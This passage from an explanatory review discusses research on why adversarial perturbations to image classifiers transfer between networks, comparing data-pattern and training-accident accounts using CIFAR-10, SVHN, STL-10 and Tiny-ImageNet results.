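In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary attacks produce each kind of example. They scored each example by its effect on the average output of the four other networks they had used to test transfer. For an original image x and its adversarial version x′, the score is

score = distance between the average outputs for x and x′ / typical distance between the two classes

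The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of label probabilities are identical. The denominator is the average distance between pairs of ordinary images, one from the original class and one from the class the attack produced. A score near 1 means the other networks respond to x′ as if it came from a different class. A score near 0 means the perturbation fooled only the network it was made for. Crawford and colleagues call such an example an adversarial bug.

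The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below each of three cut-offs on CIFAR-10. The last column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which keeps the loss low even when the network's weights change slightly.

| l-infinity budget | Ordinary network, below 0.01 | Ordinary network, below 0.05 | Ordinary network, below 0.10 | SAM network, below 0.10 |
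|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

At the smallest budget, the share of perturbations that are bugs ranges from under a quarter to almost two thirds depending on the cut-off, and Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds of perturbation probably lie on a continuum. But bugs clearly become rarer as the budget grows. At 8/255, where Nakkiran had to search deliberately for perturbations that don't transfer, an ordinary attack almost never produced one.

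The score can't prove that data patterns cause transfer, because it uses transfer to decide which examples contain them. Crawford and colleagues therefore checked it against a property that doesn't depend on other networks. They had trained their networks on randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured images, which encourages networks to use patterns that survive such changes. When they applied the same changes to ordinary adversarial examples, 95.1% kept the wrong label. Of the examples made with Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% did, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. This is good evidence that the two kinds of example work differently, but weaker evidence about the low-scoring examples from ordinary attacks, which the test did not examine separately.

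The SAM results also point to two separate weaknesses. SAM greatly reduced the share of bugs at small budgets, but it did not make the data patterns harder to reverse. The average l2 perturbation needed was 0.38 with or without SAM, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, SAM cut the share of examples scoring below 0.10 from 34.7% to 0.2% at a budget of 3/255.

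Some of the low-scoring perturbations may be too short to cross the other networks' boundaries. Lengthening them without changing their direction would show how many are specific to one network.

### When two networks make different mistakes

If an adversarial example contains patterns of a particular wrong class, every network it fools should choose that class. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested this on three ten-class image datasets. They used only images that the source and target networks both classified correctly and whose perturbed versions fooled the source. They recorded whether the target gave the correct label, the same wrong label as the source, or a different wrong label.

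Most of the examples that fooled the target caused the same mistake in both networks. Same mistakes were more common when the two networks' boundaries were close, as measured by Tramèr and colleagues' inter-boundary distance along the source's gradient. The correlation was stronger than −0.90 in every case shown in the main results. The same networks can therefore be described as having both close boundaries and common patterns.

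Two networks with the same design and starting weights can make different mistakes on the same adversarial example, even when they differ only in random details of training such as the order of the images. In one test on the STL-10 dataset, two such networks made different mistakes on about 20% of examples under a one-step attack aimed at a chosen label. Allowing larger perturbations caused the same mistake more often but did not reduce the share of different mistakes.

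Waseda and colleagues propose that a perturbation can contain patterns of several classes, which networks weigh differently. If a perturbed cat image contains both dog and frog patterns, one network may classify it as a dog and another as a frog. To test this, they perturbed each image to push one network towards one random label and a second network towards another. They then ran the relabelling experiment twice on the same perturbed images, once with each network's labels.

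For two CIFAR-10 networks with the same design and starting weights, new networks trained with one set of labels reached 50% to 54% accuracy on ordinary images, and those trained with the other set reached about 59%. The same perturbations therefore contained useful patterns of both classes. Results for a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 were less consistent. With the labels aimed at the VGG-16, a new VGG-16 reached 71.0% but a new ResNet-18 reached only 10.2%. Waseda and colleagues count the ResNet-18 result as better than chance, but guessing would give 10%.

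These results are consistent with the data account but weaken its third step. Models may use the same patterns but weight them differently, so the data alone do not determine how a perturbation affects a particular model. Allowing for different weights also makes the account harder to refute, because they could explain almost any disagreement between models after the fact. The experiment used perturbations designed to contain patterns from two classes, so it shows that different weights can lead to different mistakes, but not that they usually do. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether other mechanisms contribute.

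### The patterns also depend on the training task

Even the set of patterns available to learn may not depend on the images alone. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built images containing only the non-robust features of a network trained with labels. They then trained other networks on these images without labels, using methods such as contrastive learning, which trains a network to respond similarly to altered copies of the same image. Finally, they tested how well a linear classifier could predict the labels from what the networks had learned.

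On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, training with labels on non-robust features alone gave 65% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave, while contrastive learning gave only 7%. With robust features, training with labels gave 88% and contrastive learning gave 78%. Adversarial examples hardly transferred between networks trained by different methods.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, since they extracted the features from networks trained with labels, and a network trained without labels might find other fragile patterns in the original photographs. But their results undermine the idea that any network would learn the same fragile patterns from the same images.

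Some fragile patterns seem to be small parts of visible ones. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) trained networks on relabelled images and tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. On nine classes of animals, accuracy was 22% to 24%, about twice chance, even with a fixed relabelling order. If the fragile patterns were unrelated to visible ones, as a camera artefact would be, the networks could not have learned anything relevant to this test from them. Springer and colleagues suggest that the patterns are more like a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose.

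*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that each slightly robust network it tested shared features with every ordinary network, while no ordinary network shared many features with all the others. This may be why slightly robust networks are good sources for transfer attacks. Ordinary networks may each learn a different set of fragile details from images of the same objects.

### How the two accounts fit together

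The data account better explains why attacks transfer between different designs, why networks often make the same mistake, and why a network can learn from apparently mislabelled images. The class-mean shift also supports this account, since it uses only the data and fools several kinds of model. Accidents of training better explain Nakkiran's perturbations and the low scores at small budgets. Neither account alone explains the networks that Yang and colleagues trained to have different weaknesses. All of them learned from the same photographs, so the data must contain more useful patterns than one network needs, and training must affect which ones it uses. The XOR and superposition examples show the same thing in artificial tasks.

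Both accounts can apply to a single perturbation, and they conflict only if each is meant to explain every adversarial example. Suppose each network's gradient, scaled to length 1, is the sum of a part common to all networks and a part specific to that network, which is perpendicular to the common part and to the other networks' specific parts. The cosine between two networks' gradients is then the squared length of the common part. For a cosine of 0.02, typical of the ImageNet networks that Liu, Chen and colleagues compared, the common part has a length of only 0.14.

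An ordinary gradient attack on such a network moves mostly in private directions, but it also moves further in the common direction when its budget is larger. Removing the common part, much as Nakkiran's attack does, would reduce the effect on the source network by only about 1%.

Changing the data while keeping the training method fixed is a more direct way to separate the causes. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 images to match an adversarially trained network's internal features. A network trained normally on the rebuilt images had 48.2% accuracy under attack with an l2 budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% for one trained normally on the original images. The data therefore contribute to the weakness. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, accuracy under attack was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Most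 of the successful attacks also changed the output of other networks trained on the rebuilt images, so fragile patterns had either remained after the rebuilding or formed again from the robust ones.

A fuller test would vary the data and the network design separately. If shared directions come mainly from the data, attacks should transfer better between different designs trained on the same images than between identical designs trained on different images of the same classes. Szegedy and colleagues' early MNIST results point that way. Their near-minimal perturbations transferred better to a network with different layer sizes than to one trained on the other half of the data. But both halves came from the same dataset and should contain the same general patterns, so some of what the networks trained on the same images shared must have come from those particular images. Neither patterns common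 to the whole dataset nor quirks of a single network would explain it.
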